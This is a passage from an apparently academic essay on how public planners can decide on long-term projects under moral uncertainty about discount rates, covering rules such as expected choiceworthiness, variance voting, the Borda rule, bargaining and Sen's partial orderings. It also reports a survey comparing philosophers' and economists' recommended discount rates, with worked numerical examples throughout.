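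The choice between these scales depends on whether someone with a δ of 3% cares less about later people than someone with a δ of zero does, or cares more about people today. MacAskill and colleagues discuss a similar question about a person who favours their own family and then becomes impartial. That person might raise the value they give strangers to that of family, or lower the value they give family to that of strangers. Both positions rank every option the same way, but MacAskill and colleagues treat them as different moral theories, and think the person's reasons for changing their mind show which is more plausible. The usual argument for a zero δ is that people don't matter less because they are born later. This argument raises the value of later people to that of people today, so it supports the scale that gives +7.4.

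Other comparisons also seem straightforward. One version of utilitarianism counts only people who exist now, while another counts everyone who will ever live. Helping people who exist now presumably has the same value under both.

Views that disagree about inequality, such as those of people with different values of η, are much harder to compare. MacAskill and colleagues use the example of utilitarianism and prioritarianism, the view that benefits matter more when they go to people who are worse off. Suppose a drug would give each of two people nine more years of life. On both views, saving both people is twice as good as saving one, so one could try to use the value of saving the second person as a common unit. But if the prioritarian measures the value of a life by the square root of its length, the exchange rate depends on the people's age. One prioritarian unit equals nine utilitarian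 units when the two people are 16, and nearly twice that when they are 64. John Broome called the problem of comparison "devastating" for this whole approach, and Derek Parfit called it "fatal".

Keeping one scale over time works like the shifting weights that make a planner consistent, so the 3% view gradually loses influence. By year 50, the planner will choose as if their credence in the zero view had risen from 40% to about 75%, even if they have heard no new arguments for it.

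### Giving each view an equal say

If there is no fact about how two views compare, the planner could rescale them so that neither has more influence than its credence justifies. The philosopher Ted Lockhart suggested treating the gap between the best and worst options as the same size on every view. MacAskill and colleagues object that this gives too much influence to views that put almost every action into one of two categories. Suppose Sophie has 1% credence in the view that lying is absolutely wrong and 99% in a form of utilitarianism on which the worst possible outcome is ten billion lives of agony. If she makes the gaps equal across everything she might ever do, a lie becomes as bad on the first view as ten billion lives of agony are on the second, and she mustn't lie even to a murderer looking for her family.

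They prefer to equalise the variance, a measure of how widely a view's values are spread around their average. For each view, the planner divides the values of the options by their standard deviation (the square root of the variance), and then maximises expected choiceworthiness. This method, called variance voting, removes all information about the stakes when there are only two options. The gap between building and doing nothing is 100 on the zero view and 54 on the 3% view, but after rescaling it is 2 on both. The project then scores 0.4 × 2 − 0.6 × 2 = −0.4, so the planner rejects it.

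Some moral views rank options but give no measure of how much better one is than another. For Kant, murder is worse than lying and lying is worse than failing to help someone, but it may make no sense to ask which difference is larger. MacAskill and colleagues recommend the Borda rule for such views. On each view, an option gains one point for every option ranked below it and loses one for every option ranked above it. The planner multiplies these scores by their credence in each view and adds them up. With methods that instead look for the winner of head-to-head contests, becoming more confident in a view can produce a result that is worse by that view's own standards.

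To compare the rules, suppose the planner may also be able to build the smaller project or an oversized one:

| Option | Cost now | Gain in 50 years | Value at δ = 0 | Value at δ = 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original project | 100 | 200 | +100 | −54 |
| Smaller project | 30 | 120 | +90 | −3 |
| Oversized project | 300 | 350 | +50 | −220 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The planner's choice then depends on the rule and on which other options are available:

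| Rule | Original or nothing | Smaller project also available | Oversized project also available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likeliest view | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Expected choiceworthiness | Original | Smaller | Original |
| Variance voting | Nothing | Smaller | Original |
| Borda rule | Nothing | Nothing | Original |

The Borda rule misses the smaller project's advantage because it ignores the size of the differences. The last column shows a more serious problem. The oversized project is worse than the original on both views, so nobody would choose it, but adding it to the list makes the planner build the original project under both variance voting and the Borda rule. An official who wanted the original project could therefore get it by proposing a worse one. Under variance voting, the choice changes because the oversized project greatly widens the spread of values on the 3% view, which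 makes the gap between the original project and doing nothing small by comparison.

A planner could avoid this by rescaling each view over every conceivable option. MacAskill and colleagues tentatively prefer to use only the available options, because nobody could survey all the conceivable ones. Counting two versions of the same option separately also changes the result, so they give each option a size that its versions share.

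### Bargaining, parliaments and divided budgets

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, treat the decision as a negotiation inside the planner's head. Each view has an imaginary negotiator, who compares any proposed deal with what would happen if the talks failed. They use a solution due to the mathematician John Nash, which selects the deal with the largest product of gains. With the credences as exponents, the planner maximises

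(gain on the zero view)^0.4 × (gain on the 3% view)^0.6

Suppose that if the talks fail, a lottery decides, with a 40% chance of following the zero view and a 60% chance of following the 3% view. If the only options are the original project and nothing, no deal improves on the lottery for both sides, so the planner leaves the decision to chance. If the smaller project is also available, both negotiators prefer it to the lottery. It is worth 90 units on the zero view and −3 on the 3% view, while the lottery is worth 40 and −22. The smaller project also has the largest product of gains over the lottery. The planner doesn't need a common scale for the two views, because multiplying all the values on one view by 4.4 multiplies every product by 4.4 and leaves their ranking unchanged.

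The result depends on what happens if the talks fail, which isn't obvious when the negotiators are imaginary. It can also depend on whether they negotiate decisions separately or together. A planner who considered sea walls and pensions together, for example, might find trades that would be missed by considering them one at a time.

The moral parliament is a similar idea. According to *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty*, the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed it in 2009 but left many details open. Each view gets delegates in an imaginary parliament in proportion to the planner's credence in it, and the delegates bargain for support and then vote. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, base their preferred version on proportional chances voting, in which an option with 40% of the votes has a 40% chance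 of winning. Under ordinary majority voting, the 60 delegates for the 3% view could ignore the other 40. Under proportional chances voting, every vote adds to an option's chances, so both groups have a reason to settle on the smaller project. But if they fail to agree, a lottery would decide whether to build a flood barrier, and a public official would have to explain that to taxpayers.

A planner could also divide the money. *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty*, by the philosopher Harry Lloyd, describes a donor with a 60% credence in a view that favours global health charities and a 40% credence in one that favours charities for future generations. An initially plausible answer is to split the money between the two causes in the same proportions. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant point out that large philanthropists already distribute billions of dollars in roughly this way, although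 no earlier theory of moral uncertainty supported the practice. In *Wheeling and dealing*, Plant (2022) adds bargaining to the idea, so that each view's representative receives a share of the resources and can then trade with the others.

With a budget of 100 units and a project that can be any size, the planner would spend 40 units on the project and 60 on people today. Splitting the budget suits research better than flood barriers, since a partly built barrier may protect nobody. The split also has a lower expected value, about +3 compared with +7.4 for the full project.

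### Views with very high stakes

A rule that responds to stakes may let a very unlikely view determine the choice, which philosophers call fanaticism. Suppose a different project costs 100 units now and yields one unit every year for ever. At a δ of 3%, the gains are worth 33 units and the project is a clear mistake. At 0.1%, they are worth 1,000 units, so a planner who maximises expected choiceworthiness should build the project if their credence in that view is above 7%. At 0.01%, the gains are worth 10,000 units and a credence of 0.7% is enough. With a δ of zero and an endless future, the gains are infinite, so any credence above zero is enough.

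In an example from the philosopher Brian Hedden, a policy would increase the world's population from 6 billion to 24 billion but halve average happiness. A planner who puts total and average happiness on the same scale in the most natural way should adopt the policy unless they are more than 99.9999999% confident that average happiness is what matters.

The planner can't avoid the problem by giving such views no credence, because that would mean being certain that no argument could ever make them more plausible. The rule fails when values are infinite, because a planner with some credence that building is infinitely good and some that it is infinitely bad can't calculate a total. MacAskill and colleagues reply that uncertainty about facts creates the same difficulty, since even a tiny chance of an infinitely good heaven could determine everything a person does. They expect any solution to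 the factual problem to solve the moral one too. This is a reasonable defence of treating the two kinds of uncertainty alike, but it leaves the planner without a way to choose until a solution is found.

They also suggest treating some absolute prohibitions as mere rankings and using the Borda rule for them. Variance voting limits the problem too. When the planner can only build or do nothing, a view with 7% credence has 7% of the influence, however large its finite stakes. An early summary of *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* describes bargaining as somewhat less prone to fanaticism, but tentatively concludes that maximising expected choiceworthiness is better overall. A later version compares bargaining with a form of that rule that rescales the views, and leaves open which is better. Under all these protections, the planner will give too little weight to an unlikely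 view's stakes if they really are much higher.

### Whose credences count

These rules were designed for one person with moral doubts. In *Moral Uncertainty and Public Justification*, Barrett and Schmidt (2024) describe three ways to apply them to a government, without choosing between them. The government could use the actual credences of a particular person, such as a minister, or the credences that it would be rational to have. It could also treat society as a single agent and work out that agent's credences from those of its members.

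A minister with a credence of 0.4 in the zero view would build the original project, and a successor with a credence of 0.3 would cancel it, even if neither the facts nor the citizens' opinions had changed. One person's private doubts seem a poor basis for deciding everyone else's taxes.

Rational credences are less personal, but they may not determine a single policy. Barrett and Schmidt suggest that a high credence in a deeply racist view may be irrational, while many different ways of dividing one's credence among the main moral theories may be rational. If any credence in the zero view between 20% and 60% is rational, one rational planner could build the project and another could refuse, because the 35% threshold lies within that range.

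The planner might consult experts to narrow the range. The share of surveyed economists who put δ at or near zero, 38%, is close to the 0.4 in the example. But the share of experts who hold a view isn't the probability that it is correct. Suppose δ must be either zero or 3%, both are equally likely at first, and each of a hundred experts independently has a 60% chance of choosing correctly. If 60 of them choose 3% and 40 choose zero, the odds in favour of 3% are 1.5²⁰, or more than 3,000 to 1. The planner's credence in zero should then be about 0.03%, not 40%. If each expert had only a 51% chance of choosing correctly, that credence should be about 31%.

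Real experts have read many of the same books and argued with one another, so their answers aren't independent. It is also unclear how reliable economists are on moral questions. A survey of experts can help the planner decide which views to take seriously, but the planner needs further assumptions about the experts to derive credences from it.

### A divided population and an uncertain mind

Using the shares of the population that hold each view may seem fairer. Consider two hypothetical countries with a hundred people each. In the divided country, 40 people are certain that δ should be zero and 60 are certain that it should be 3%. In the doubtful country, everyone has a credence of 0.4 in zero and 0.6 in 3%. The average credences are the same, so a planner who treats each country as a single uncertain agent will calculate +7.4 for both and build the original project.

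In the doubtful country, everyone who accepts the rule will agree with the decision. In the divided country, 60 people think the project does more harm than good, and the planner can't persuade them by appealing to their doubts, because they have none. The planner could argue, perhaps rightly, that they ought to be less certain, but would then be relying on rational credences rather than people's actual ones. Voting can go wrong in the doubtful country, because if everyone votes for the δ they find likelier, 3% will win unanimously and the planner will reject a project that they all have reason to support.

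An individual who sets aside a moral view also isn't being unfair to anyone. MacAskill and colleagues say that one can treat a person unfairly but not a theory. They give theories an equal say only to avoid arbitrarily favoring one over another when the theories can't be compared. Citizens, however, can claim an equal say, and those who lose a decision have to live with it and pay for it.

Citizens can also lie about their opinions, which matters because the Borda rule is easy to manipulate. MacAskill and colleagues don't mind this when the rule is applied to moral theories, because a theory can't misreport its own ranking. When the oversized project is on the list, the 60 supporters of 3% could defeat the original project by falsely ranking the oversized one above it.

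Population shares can change for reasons unrelated to the truth of any view. If supporters of a 3% discount rate are older on average, support for a zero rate may grow from 40% to 50% of the population as they die, without anyone hearing a new argument. A person whose credences changed in this way would be making a mistake, but there is nothing wrong with an electorate's views shifting as its membership changes.

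Citizens' objections should still affect what an uncertain official does. Barrett and Schmidt argue that when reasonable people object to a law, there is a significant chance that they are right. Coercion is a further reason for caution because many moral views hold that forcing people to do something is wrong in itself or needs special justification, while no plausible view treats failing to force them as wrong in itself. In the example, suppose the planner has a 10% credence that taxing unwilling people for the original project is a wrong equivalent to losing 80 units of welfare. This reduces the project's expected choiceworthiness by 8, from +7.4 to −0.6, which is enough to change the decision. The smaller project would still be worth choosing after the same deduction, which would reduce its value from +34.4 to +26.4, and people who hold the 3% view would have a much weaker objection to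 it.

Barrett and Schmidt conclude that governments should give substantial weight to whether they can justify a law to every reasonable person, but may pass a law that fails this test when the moral stakes are high enough. One of their main examples is a law that protects people in the far future. Some reasonable citizens deny that governments have duties to future people, but there may be so many future people that ignoring their interests would be a disaster if those citizens are wrong. Much of climate policy and nuclear waste policy could fall under this exception. The argument for the exception multiplies a modest credence by a very large number of people, which is also how fanaticism arises, so an official who relies on it needs to say what credence would be too low to justify overriding the people who object.

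## Agreeing on policies without agreeing on values

A planner has to override people only when they disagree about the policy, and people with different values sometimes want the same one. Someone with a δ of zero and someone with a δ of 3% may both approve a cheap flood barrier that would prevent enormous damage. The planner can then build it without deciding whose δ is right.

### A ranking with gaps

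In *Reason and Justice*, the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen (2016) rejects the common assumption that reasoning about a choice is unfinished until it identifies the best option. He calls an option optimal if it is at least as good as every alternative, and maximal if no alternative is better. The optimal and maximal options are the same when a person can rank every pair of options, but when some pairs have no ranking, an option can be maximal without being optimal.

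Sen imagines Ashraf, who can stop only one of two terrorist attacks. One would destroy the ancient city of Nineveh without killing anyone, and the other would kill a thousand people elsewhere. Even after careful thought, Ashraf may be unable to say that stopping either attack is at least as good as stopping the other. He can still be sure that losing Nineveh would be better than losing all of Syria, so his ranking is a partial ordering. If all his other options are worse than stopping either attack, he can sensibly stop either one.

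Sen applies the same idea to societies. Each person forms a ranking they can defend after listening to others and trying to be objective, and the planner relies on the comparisons they all share. Adam Smith and Mary Wollstonecraft both wanted to abolish slavery, and they didn't need to agree on what a perfectly just society would look like to want this. Sen suspects Smith would have given markets a larger role after abolition.

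Millner and Heal also quote Sen's view that conflicting moral arguments can survive even the most vigorous scrutiny. They take this as a reason to look for fair ways to combine the surviving views. A planner who instead uses a partial ordering keeps the views separate and acts where they agree.

### Three projects

Suppose that, after a long public debate, people can still defend discount rates from 1% to 4%. The planner is considering three projects that each cost 100 now and pay once, in fifty years. A project with a payoff of B breaks even at the rate r for which

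100 × (1 + r)^50 = B

It is worth building at any lower rate.

| Project | Payoff in 50 years | Break-even rate | Net value today at 1% | Net value today at 4% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sea wall | 1,000 | 4.7% | +508 | +41 |
| Reservoir | 300 | 2.2% | +82 | −58 |
| Tunnel | 130 | 0.5% | −21 | −82 |

Everyone approves the sea wall and rejects the tunnel, but people disagree about the reservoir. If the sea wall were unavailable and the planner could afford only one project, the choice would be among the reservoir, the tunnel and doing nothing. The tunnel is worse than the other two at every accepted rate. The reservoir and doing nothing are both maximal, but neither is optimal.

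The longer people have to wait for the payoff, the more projects they will disagree about:

| Years until the payoff | Everyone rejects a payoff below | Everyone approves a payoff above |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 110 | 148 |
| 50 | 164 | 711 |
| 100 | 270 | 5,050 |
| 200 | 732 | 255,000 |

The upper limit is (1.04/1.01)^t times the lower one, a ratio of 1.3 at ten years, 19 at a hundred and about 350 at two hundred. Everyone would approve the flood barrier at a price below about $19,800 and reject it above $370,000. The method therefore settles most arguments about ten-year projects but few about projects that take centuries to pay off.

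The planner needs to check only the lowest and highest rates when a project has a single payoff, but must also check the rates between them when costs and benefits arrive on several dates. Citizens with a δ of 1% and 5% both wanted the project described earlier, but it was not worth doing at 3%, so a planner who accepted all three values could not say that everyone supported it.

### Which values count

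In *Unlocatable Justice*, a review of Sen's *The Idea of Justice*, Bénicourt (2010) objects that people will agree only as far as their views already overlap. People with different ideas of justice may disagree about famine, just as they may about income tax. Even if they agree that famine is unjust, they may disagree about how to end it. Sen argues that we can compare Kilimanjaro with McKinley without knowing that Everest is the highest mountain. Bénicourt replies that everyone accepts height as the measure of a mountain, but people disagree about the right measure of justice.

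The sea wall partly answers this objection, because people who use 1% and people who use 4% both approve it, even though they apply different measures. But how much people agree does depend on which measures the planner admits. The economists whom Drupp and colleagues surveyed recommended rates from 0 to 10%. If the planner admitted that whole range, a project costing 100 would have to pay more than 11,700 in fifty years to win everyone's approval. If debate instead ruled out every rate above 2%, everyone would approve the reservoir.

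Sen argues that ethical reasons must be subject to some discipline, and one much-discussed test is impartiality. A taxpayer who defends a high discount rate only because it keeps taxes down would fail this test. But people who pass the test can still disagree about many things. Sen doubts that people who didn't know their own position in society would all agree on how to weigh economic equality against personal liberty. Likewise, people who didn't know which generation they belonged to might choose different values of η.

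### Philosophers and economists on the same rate

*Philosophers and economists agree on climate policy paths but for different reasons* (Nesje, Drupp and colleagues, 2023) provides some evidence that different moral views can support the same policy. The researchers gave philosophers the questionnaire that economists had answered in 2014. By searching philosophy databases and asking well-known academics for names, they found 46 philosophers whose publications showed some expertise in discounting. Between October 2016 and April 2017, 29 of them replied. All but one wrote comments, but only 15 gave any numbers.

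| | Philosophers who answered | Philosophers' median | Economists' median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure time preference (δ) | 14 | 0 | 0.5% |
| Inequality aversion (η) | 10 | 1.25 | 1 |
| Growth per person (g) | 10 | 1.5% | 1.6% |
| Weight on justice rather than market returns | 13 | 80% | 70% |
| Recommended discount rate | 11 | 2.4% | 2% |

Of the philosophers who gave a δ, 64% chose zero, compared with 25% of the economists. Yet the average recommended discount rate was 2.3% in both groups. Ten of the 11 philosophers and 77% of the economists would be comfortable recommending 2%. *Philosophers and Economists Can Agree on the Intergenerational Discount Rate*, an earlier version of the paper, reports that fewer than two thirds of each group accept 3% and only one philosopher accepts a rate above 5%.

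Nesje and colleagues then put the philosophers' values into the updated DICE model that Hänsel and colleagues had used for the economists. They ran it once for each of the ten philosophers who had given both δ and η, and once with the medians of those ten (δ = 0.075%, η = 1.25).

| | Carbon price in 2020, per ton of CO₂ | Warming by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Philosophers' median values | $219 | 1.4°C |
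| Economists' median values | $227 | 1.4°C |
| Median of the philosophers' separate runs | $112 | 1.8°C |
| Median of the economists' separate runs | $130 | 1.8°C |

(These prices are in 2020 dollars, which probably explains why the economists' figures are about 9% higher than those Hänsel and colleagues gave.)

The groups' policies match because their differences on δ and η almost cancel out. The philosophers' lower δ reduces their discount rate, but their higher η raises it as long as the economy grows. At 2% growth, the Ramsey rule gives 2.6% with the philosophers' medians and 2.5% with the economists'. The two rates are identical when growth is 1.7%, which is also the economists' average forecast. The agreement therefore depends partly on forecast growth. If growth stopped, the philosophers would discount at 0.075% and value the flood barrier at $928,000, while the economists would discount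 at 0.5% and value it at $607,000.

The medians also hide disagreement within each group. Four of the ten philosophers' runs lead to at least 2°C of warming by 2100, as do about a quarter of the economists'. These views therefore do not all support the 2°C limit.

The two groups' comments differ more than the numbers they gave. Economists mostly wanted to improve the Ramsey rule, for instance by allowing for uncertainty, inequality within generations or the growing scarcity of unspoiled nature. Philosophers more often doubted that a formula for adding up welfare could capture what people owe to their successors. One philosopher set both δ and η at zero for wrongful harm, such as climate damage, and chose a δ of 3% and an η of 1.5 for all other effects. At 2% growth, these values give a discount rate of zero for climate damage and 6% for an ordinary public investment.

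Another philosopher would approve a project only if we owe its benefits to later generations and can't provide them more cheaply in some other way. Others defended extra concern for people near to us, or proposed giving priority to the worst-off generations, whenever they live. Some economists also wanted to depart from the standard framework. One suggested setting physical limits on damage to the climate and biodiversity, then using discounting only to choose among policies that stay within those limits.

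In *Philosophers agree with economists on climate action*, the University of Copenhagen said the findings suggested a consensus between the two disciplines. That seems too strong, because 18 of the 29 philosophers recommended no discount rate at all, and the agreement on 2% is only among the minority who did. Some of the 18 said they lacked the expertise, but others thought the question was misguided, and one called the approach "fundamentally wrong-headed".

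Nesje and colleagues found no sign that philosophers who gave numbers differed from those who didn't in gender, location or seniority, but this doesn't show that the two sets of philosophers held similar moral views. They also found no statistically significant difference between the philosophers' and economists' discount rates, although with only 11 philosophers the test could easily have missed one. One respondent predicted that any match with the economists would be "poorly informed agreement" and would give the economists' recommendations undue support.

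### Agreeing on a result or on a principle

Lawyers are used to agreements of this kind. In *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (1994) calls them incompletely theorised agreements. People accept a particular result and a modest reason for it without agreeing on a deeper theory. For instance, people may all want to protect endangered species, some because they believe we have duties to nature, some because they want stable ecosystems and others because an obscure plant might provide a medicine.

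Sunstein thinks such agreements suit judges, who have to decide many cases quickly and go on working together. They also let people show respect by not attacking one another's deepest commitments when a decision doesn't require it. *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995) describes how people who disagree about an abstraction move to something more particular. A committee that can't agree on δ could discuss the sea wall instead.

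People may also agree on a principle but disagree about particular cases, as when they agree that murder is wrong but disagree about abortion. Legislators create regulatory agencies by agreeing that rules should be "feasible" or "reasonable", and leave others to work out what that means. Similarly, a law requiring officials to consider future generations could win votes from both people with a δ of zero and people with a δ of 3%. Legal Theory Lexicon (2004) points out that such vague agreements can hide large disagreements about particular cases.

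John Rawls hoped for a deeper agreement on principles, which he called an overlapping consensus. Utilitarians, Kantians and religious believers would each find reasons in their own doctrine to support the same basic principles of justice. They would accept those principles as morally right, not as a truce that one side would abandon once it became strong enough.

Agreement on a single project is easier to reach than an overlapping consensus, but it may not last. If the cost of the sea wall rose from 100 to 150, people with a discount rate of 4% would withdraw their support, because they value its payoff at 141. A shared principle, such as never leaving later people below a decent standard of living, would still apply after the cost changed. But people would first have to accept it, and then agree on what counts as decent.

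### Justifying a policy to everyone

Agreement makes a policy easier to carry out, and some philosophers think it also determines whether a government may impose the policy. Rawls argued that political power is legitimate only under a constitution whose essentials all citizens can reasonably be expected to accept. He thought that when these essentials or basic justice are at stake, citizens and officials should give reasons that people with other religions and philosophies could share. On this view, a minister should not defend a δ of zero by declaring that utilitarianism is true.

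Rawls thought that many tax and environmental laws raise no question of this kind, so a decision to build an ordinary sea wall might not need to meet the requirement. But how much each generation must save for the next seems to be a question of basic justice. A discount rate that governs all public investment is therefore harder to exempt.

The philosopher Gerald Gaus applied public justification much more widely but didn't require people to have the same reasons. On his view, a government may impose a rule only if every reasonable person subject to it has sufficient reason to accept it. A religious believer might support the sea wall as a duty to look after creation, and an economist might support it as a good investment. The government may then tax them both for it, even though each rejects the other's reason. It may not tax someone for the reservoir if they reasonably hold a discount rate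 of 4%, unless they have another reason to accept the tax.

This seems to favour doing nothing. One reasonable person at 4% could block the reservoir even if everyone else was at 1%, while nobody could block a decision to leave it unbuilt. Defenders say this is appropriate because taxes force people to pay and inaction doesn't. Critics reply that a government also uses force when it leaves polluters alone, since its police and courts protect their power stations from anyone who might try to shut them down. If this protection also has to be acceptable to everyone, people who will suffer from the pollution have grounds to object. Most of them aren't born yet, so the result depends on whether they count as members of the public.

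Gaus also limited the bias by asking only whether people prefer a rule to having no rule on the subject, not whether they think it is the best possible rule. This difference matters little for a project that the planner must either build or reject, but more for a policy that can be stronger or weaker.

Suppose one citizen puts the damage from a tonne of carbon dioxide at $40 and another puts it at $120. Assume that emissions fall in proportion to the carbon price, and ignore who receives the revenue. Someone who estimates the damage at S then values a price of p in proportion to

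S × p − p²/2

This is greatest when p equals S and positive as long as p is below 2S. The first citizen would like a price of $40 but prefers anything up to $80 to no price. Both citizens agree that any price below $40 is too low, so they can rule those prices out and accept any price from $40 up to $80, although they still disagree about which price in that range is best.

The upper limit depends only on the citizen with the lowest estimate. The lowest carbon cost in Jaakkola and Millner's calculations was $3. If a citizen with that estimate had to accept the policy, the price could not go above $6. Gaus accepted that his requirement favours less coercive policies. Barrett and Schmidt's exception for high moral stakes would keep one low estimate from always setting the limit.

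### The cases that remain in dispute

Partial orderings give no answer about the reservoir, which is the kind of decision a planner needs help with. Sen concedes that reasoning alone can't select one of several maximal options. He recalls Buridan's ass, which starved because it couldn't work out which of two haystacks was better, though either would have been better than starving. But doing nothing about the reservoir differs from starving, because people who discount the future at 4% think it is the better option. The planner could put the choice to a majority vote or change the project until more people have reason to accept it.

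One change is to compensate the people who would lose. Millner and Heal note that almost no public project leaves everyone better off, so economists often ask whether the winners could compensate the losers, without requiring that they do. But the losers have no reason to agree unless they are actually paid. Future winners can't pay people today, but a government can borrow on their behalf. If it borrows 100 for the reservoir at 2%, it will owe 269 in fifty years and can repay this out of the 300, leaving 31.

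| How the government pays for the reservoir | Net value today at 1% | Net value today at 4% |
|---|---|---|
| Taxes now | +82 | −58 |
| Borrowing at 2%, repaid in 50 years | +19 | +4 |

People on both sides now prefer the reservoir to doing nothing, though neither side gets its first choice. Those who discount at 1% would prefer the present generation to pay, and those who discount at 4% would rather borrow the money and spend it on people alive today. John Broome and the economist Duncan Foley have proposed a World Climate Bank that would fund emissions cuts in a similar way. The arrangement fails if the interest rate is above 2.2%, or if the borrowing displaces private investment that later people would have inherited. It also makes future people pay to avoid damage that others cause, which is hard to defend if causing that damage would wrong them.

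The planner could also change who pays for the reservoir. When growth is 2%, two people could both have a discount rate of 4%, one with a δ of zero and an η of 2, the other with a δ of 2% and an η of 1. Both would value the payoff at about 42. If the government raised the 100 only from taxpayers who consume twice the average, the person with an η of 2 would count each pound they lose as a quarter of a pound lost by someone with average consumption. The cost would be 25, and the reservoir would be worth building. The person with an η of 1 would count each pound as half, so the cost would be 50 and the reservoir would not be worth building. The planner therefore has to know why people hold their discount rates to find a package they will accept, which limits how far an agreement can avoid questions of theory.

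When the facts are uncertain, a small step that leaves both options open may win wider support. Suppose the payoff of 300 is really an average, with a 30% chance of 1,000 and a 70% chance of nothing, and a quick study costing 5 would reveal the outcome. The planner could pay for the study and build only if the payoff will be 1,000. At 4%, this plan is worth 0.3 × 41 − 5, or about +7. At 1%, it is worth about +147, more than the +82 from building immediately. Everyone now supports doing the study first. Sen calls a gap in a ranking tentative when further information or thought might close it, as the study might here. If the payoff were certain to be 300, the study would provide no new information.

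Waiting for information also has irreversible effects. If a study of whether to cut emissions takes ten years, the carbon dioxide released in the meantime will still be warming the planet a century later. People with a discount rate of 1% could fairly complain that the government had followed the view of those with a rate of 4% for those ten years.

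## Whether views about the future are tastes or judgements

Views about δ and η could be tastes or judgements about what is right. If they are tastes, like a preference for tea over coffee, the planner doesn't need to ask who is right, and each person can ask the planner to count theirs. If they are judgements, like engineers' estimates of a bridge's strength, some people may be mistaken, and the planner should consider who has the better evidence and competence. Planners who add up everyone's welfare functions treat these views much like tastes, while planners who look for the best-supported values treat them as judgements.

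### Personal and ethical preferences

In 1951, Kenneth Arrow distinguished tastes, which rank outcomes by what a person will consume, from values, which also reflect that person's standards of fairness. In 1955, John Harsanyi similarly distinguished people's ordinary preferences from their ethical ones, which they would have if they set aside their own position. To identify ethical preferences, he asked what people would choose if they had an equal chance of being anyone in society.

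Applied to generations, this test leads almost directly to a δ of zero, because someone with the same chance of being born in 2050 as in 2150 has no reason to favour either date. It doesn't determine η in the same way. Harsanyi's argument requires everyone to agree on how good it is to be a particular person in particular circumstances, an assumption that Mongin (2001) considers problematic in *The impartial observer theorem of social ethics*. Without that agreement, each impartial observer arrives at their own formula, so two people could both be impartial and still disagree about how much a rich generation should give up for a poor one. Someone who thinks parents owe more to their children than to remote descendants would reject the equal chances themselves, also on ethical grounds.

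Heal and Millner accept that choosing δ is an ethical judgement, but they argue that no one can call another person's choice incorrect, just as no one can call it incorrect to prefer whisky to wine. They conclude that no rate has special status and that each should play a role in public decisions.

The comparison with whisky is strained, because people can reason about δ in ways they rarely reason about drinks. Heal and Millner themselves say that people may choose δ by thinking about fairness between generations, or about whether they can accept the amount of saving it implies. Someone who learns that a δ of zero could require saving two thirds of income may well choose a higher value. In the annexes to their review for the Treasury, Freeman and Groom recommend testing each value against both the principle behind it and its consequences, and allowing either to correct the other.

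Calling δ a taste may also weaken a person's claim on the planner. Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, notes that someone can't demand more money for libraries just because they prefer reading to gymnastics. Satisfying people's tastes matters mainly because it tends to make them better off. That is a good reason to respect a saver's impatience about their own pension, but a much weaker reason to respect their view of how much people born in 2150 should count, since the planner's decision will mostly affect others. Citizens have a better claim if such a view is a judgement, because they can demand an equal say in judging what their society should do.

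### Disagreement among equally informed people

Suppose two friends who are equally good at arithmetic each work out an equal share of a restaurant bill, and one gets $43 while the other gets $45. The philosopher David Christensen, who devised the example, thinks both should become much less confident, because neither has reason to think the other made the mistake. Another philosopher, Thomas Kelly, replies that it also matters who reasoned correctly. The friend who did the sum properly has better support for their answer and needn't treat the two answers as equally likely.

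Christensen's advice implies that an economist who favours a δ of zero and one who favours 2% should move towards each other, but only if each regards the other as equally reliable. Adam Elga also favours giving equals equal weight, but he argues that people in large moral disputes often have no reason to give each other equal weight, because they disagree about so many related questions. An economist who thinks that market behaviour reveals nothing about justice may doubt the judgement of a colleague who relies on it. The planner can't simply adopt either economist's doubts about the other, and needs some independent reason to trust one of them more.

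Even when informed people agree, the planner needs to know why. Mongin describes an urn in which, say, one ball in twenty is white and the rest are black. Two people each draw a ball and put it back without telling anyone its colour. Each then says whether the number of white balls drawn is more likely to be even (zero or two) or odd. Someone who has drawn a white ball will say odd, because an even total then has only a 5% chance. If both say odd, an observer who knows the set-up can work out that both drew white balls, so their agreement that the total is probably odd shows that it is even.

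Experts' discount rates could mislead a planner in a similar way. Suppose two economists each lower their rate from 3% to 2%, one because growth is uncertain and the other because unspoiled nature will become scarcer. If both are right and the two effects are additive, the planner should use 1%, which neither economist recommended.

Once the two people in the urn example hear each other's answers, they both revise their own. Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that people who start with the same probabilities must agree if their current probabilities are common knowledge, meaning that each knows them, knows that the other knows them, and so on. Economists have argued about δ in print since Ramsey, so their disagreement probably comes more from different starting points than from unshared information, though some starting points may still be better than others.

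### Forecasts and ethical positions

Freeman and Groom pointed out that the replies to Weitzman's survey could be either moral views or forecasts. In their example, one person gives a discount rate of 1% and another gives 7%. If these are ethical positions and the planner averages the discount factors, the combined rate falls as the horizon lengthens. More answers in the same proportions would not change the combined rate at any horizon.

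If the answers are forecasts of the same future interest rate, the errors tend to cancel out. The planner's uncertainty then depends on the likely error in the average, which shrinks as more people reply. For n independent, unbiased forecasts with an average of m and a standard deviation of σ, the rate for H years is

R(H) = m − σ² × H / (2n)

With a hundred forecasts of 1% and a hundred of 7%, m is 4%, σ is 3 percentage points and n is 200.

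| Years ahead | Ethical positions | 200 independent forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0% | 4.0% |
| 30 | 2.8% | 4.0% |
| 100 | 1.7% | 4.0% |
| 400 | 1.2% | 3.9% |

A million dollars due in a century is worth about $184,000 if the answers are ethical positions and $19,000 if they are forecasts.

Real forecasters use much of the same data, so their errors overlap. Even when Freeman and Groom counted all of Weitzman's replies as only twelve independent forecasts, the present values differed considerably:

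| | Replies as ethical positions | Replies as forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Damage from one more ton of carbon | $15.93 | $5.35 |
| Cost of decommissioning 19 closed British nuclear power stations | £45.0 billion | £37.6 billion |
| The same cost, fifty years later | £13.4 billion | £4.9 billion |
| Benefits of the first phase of the HS2 railway | £21.0 billion | £12.9 billion |

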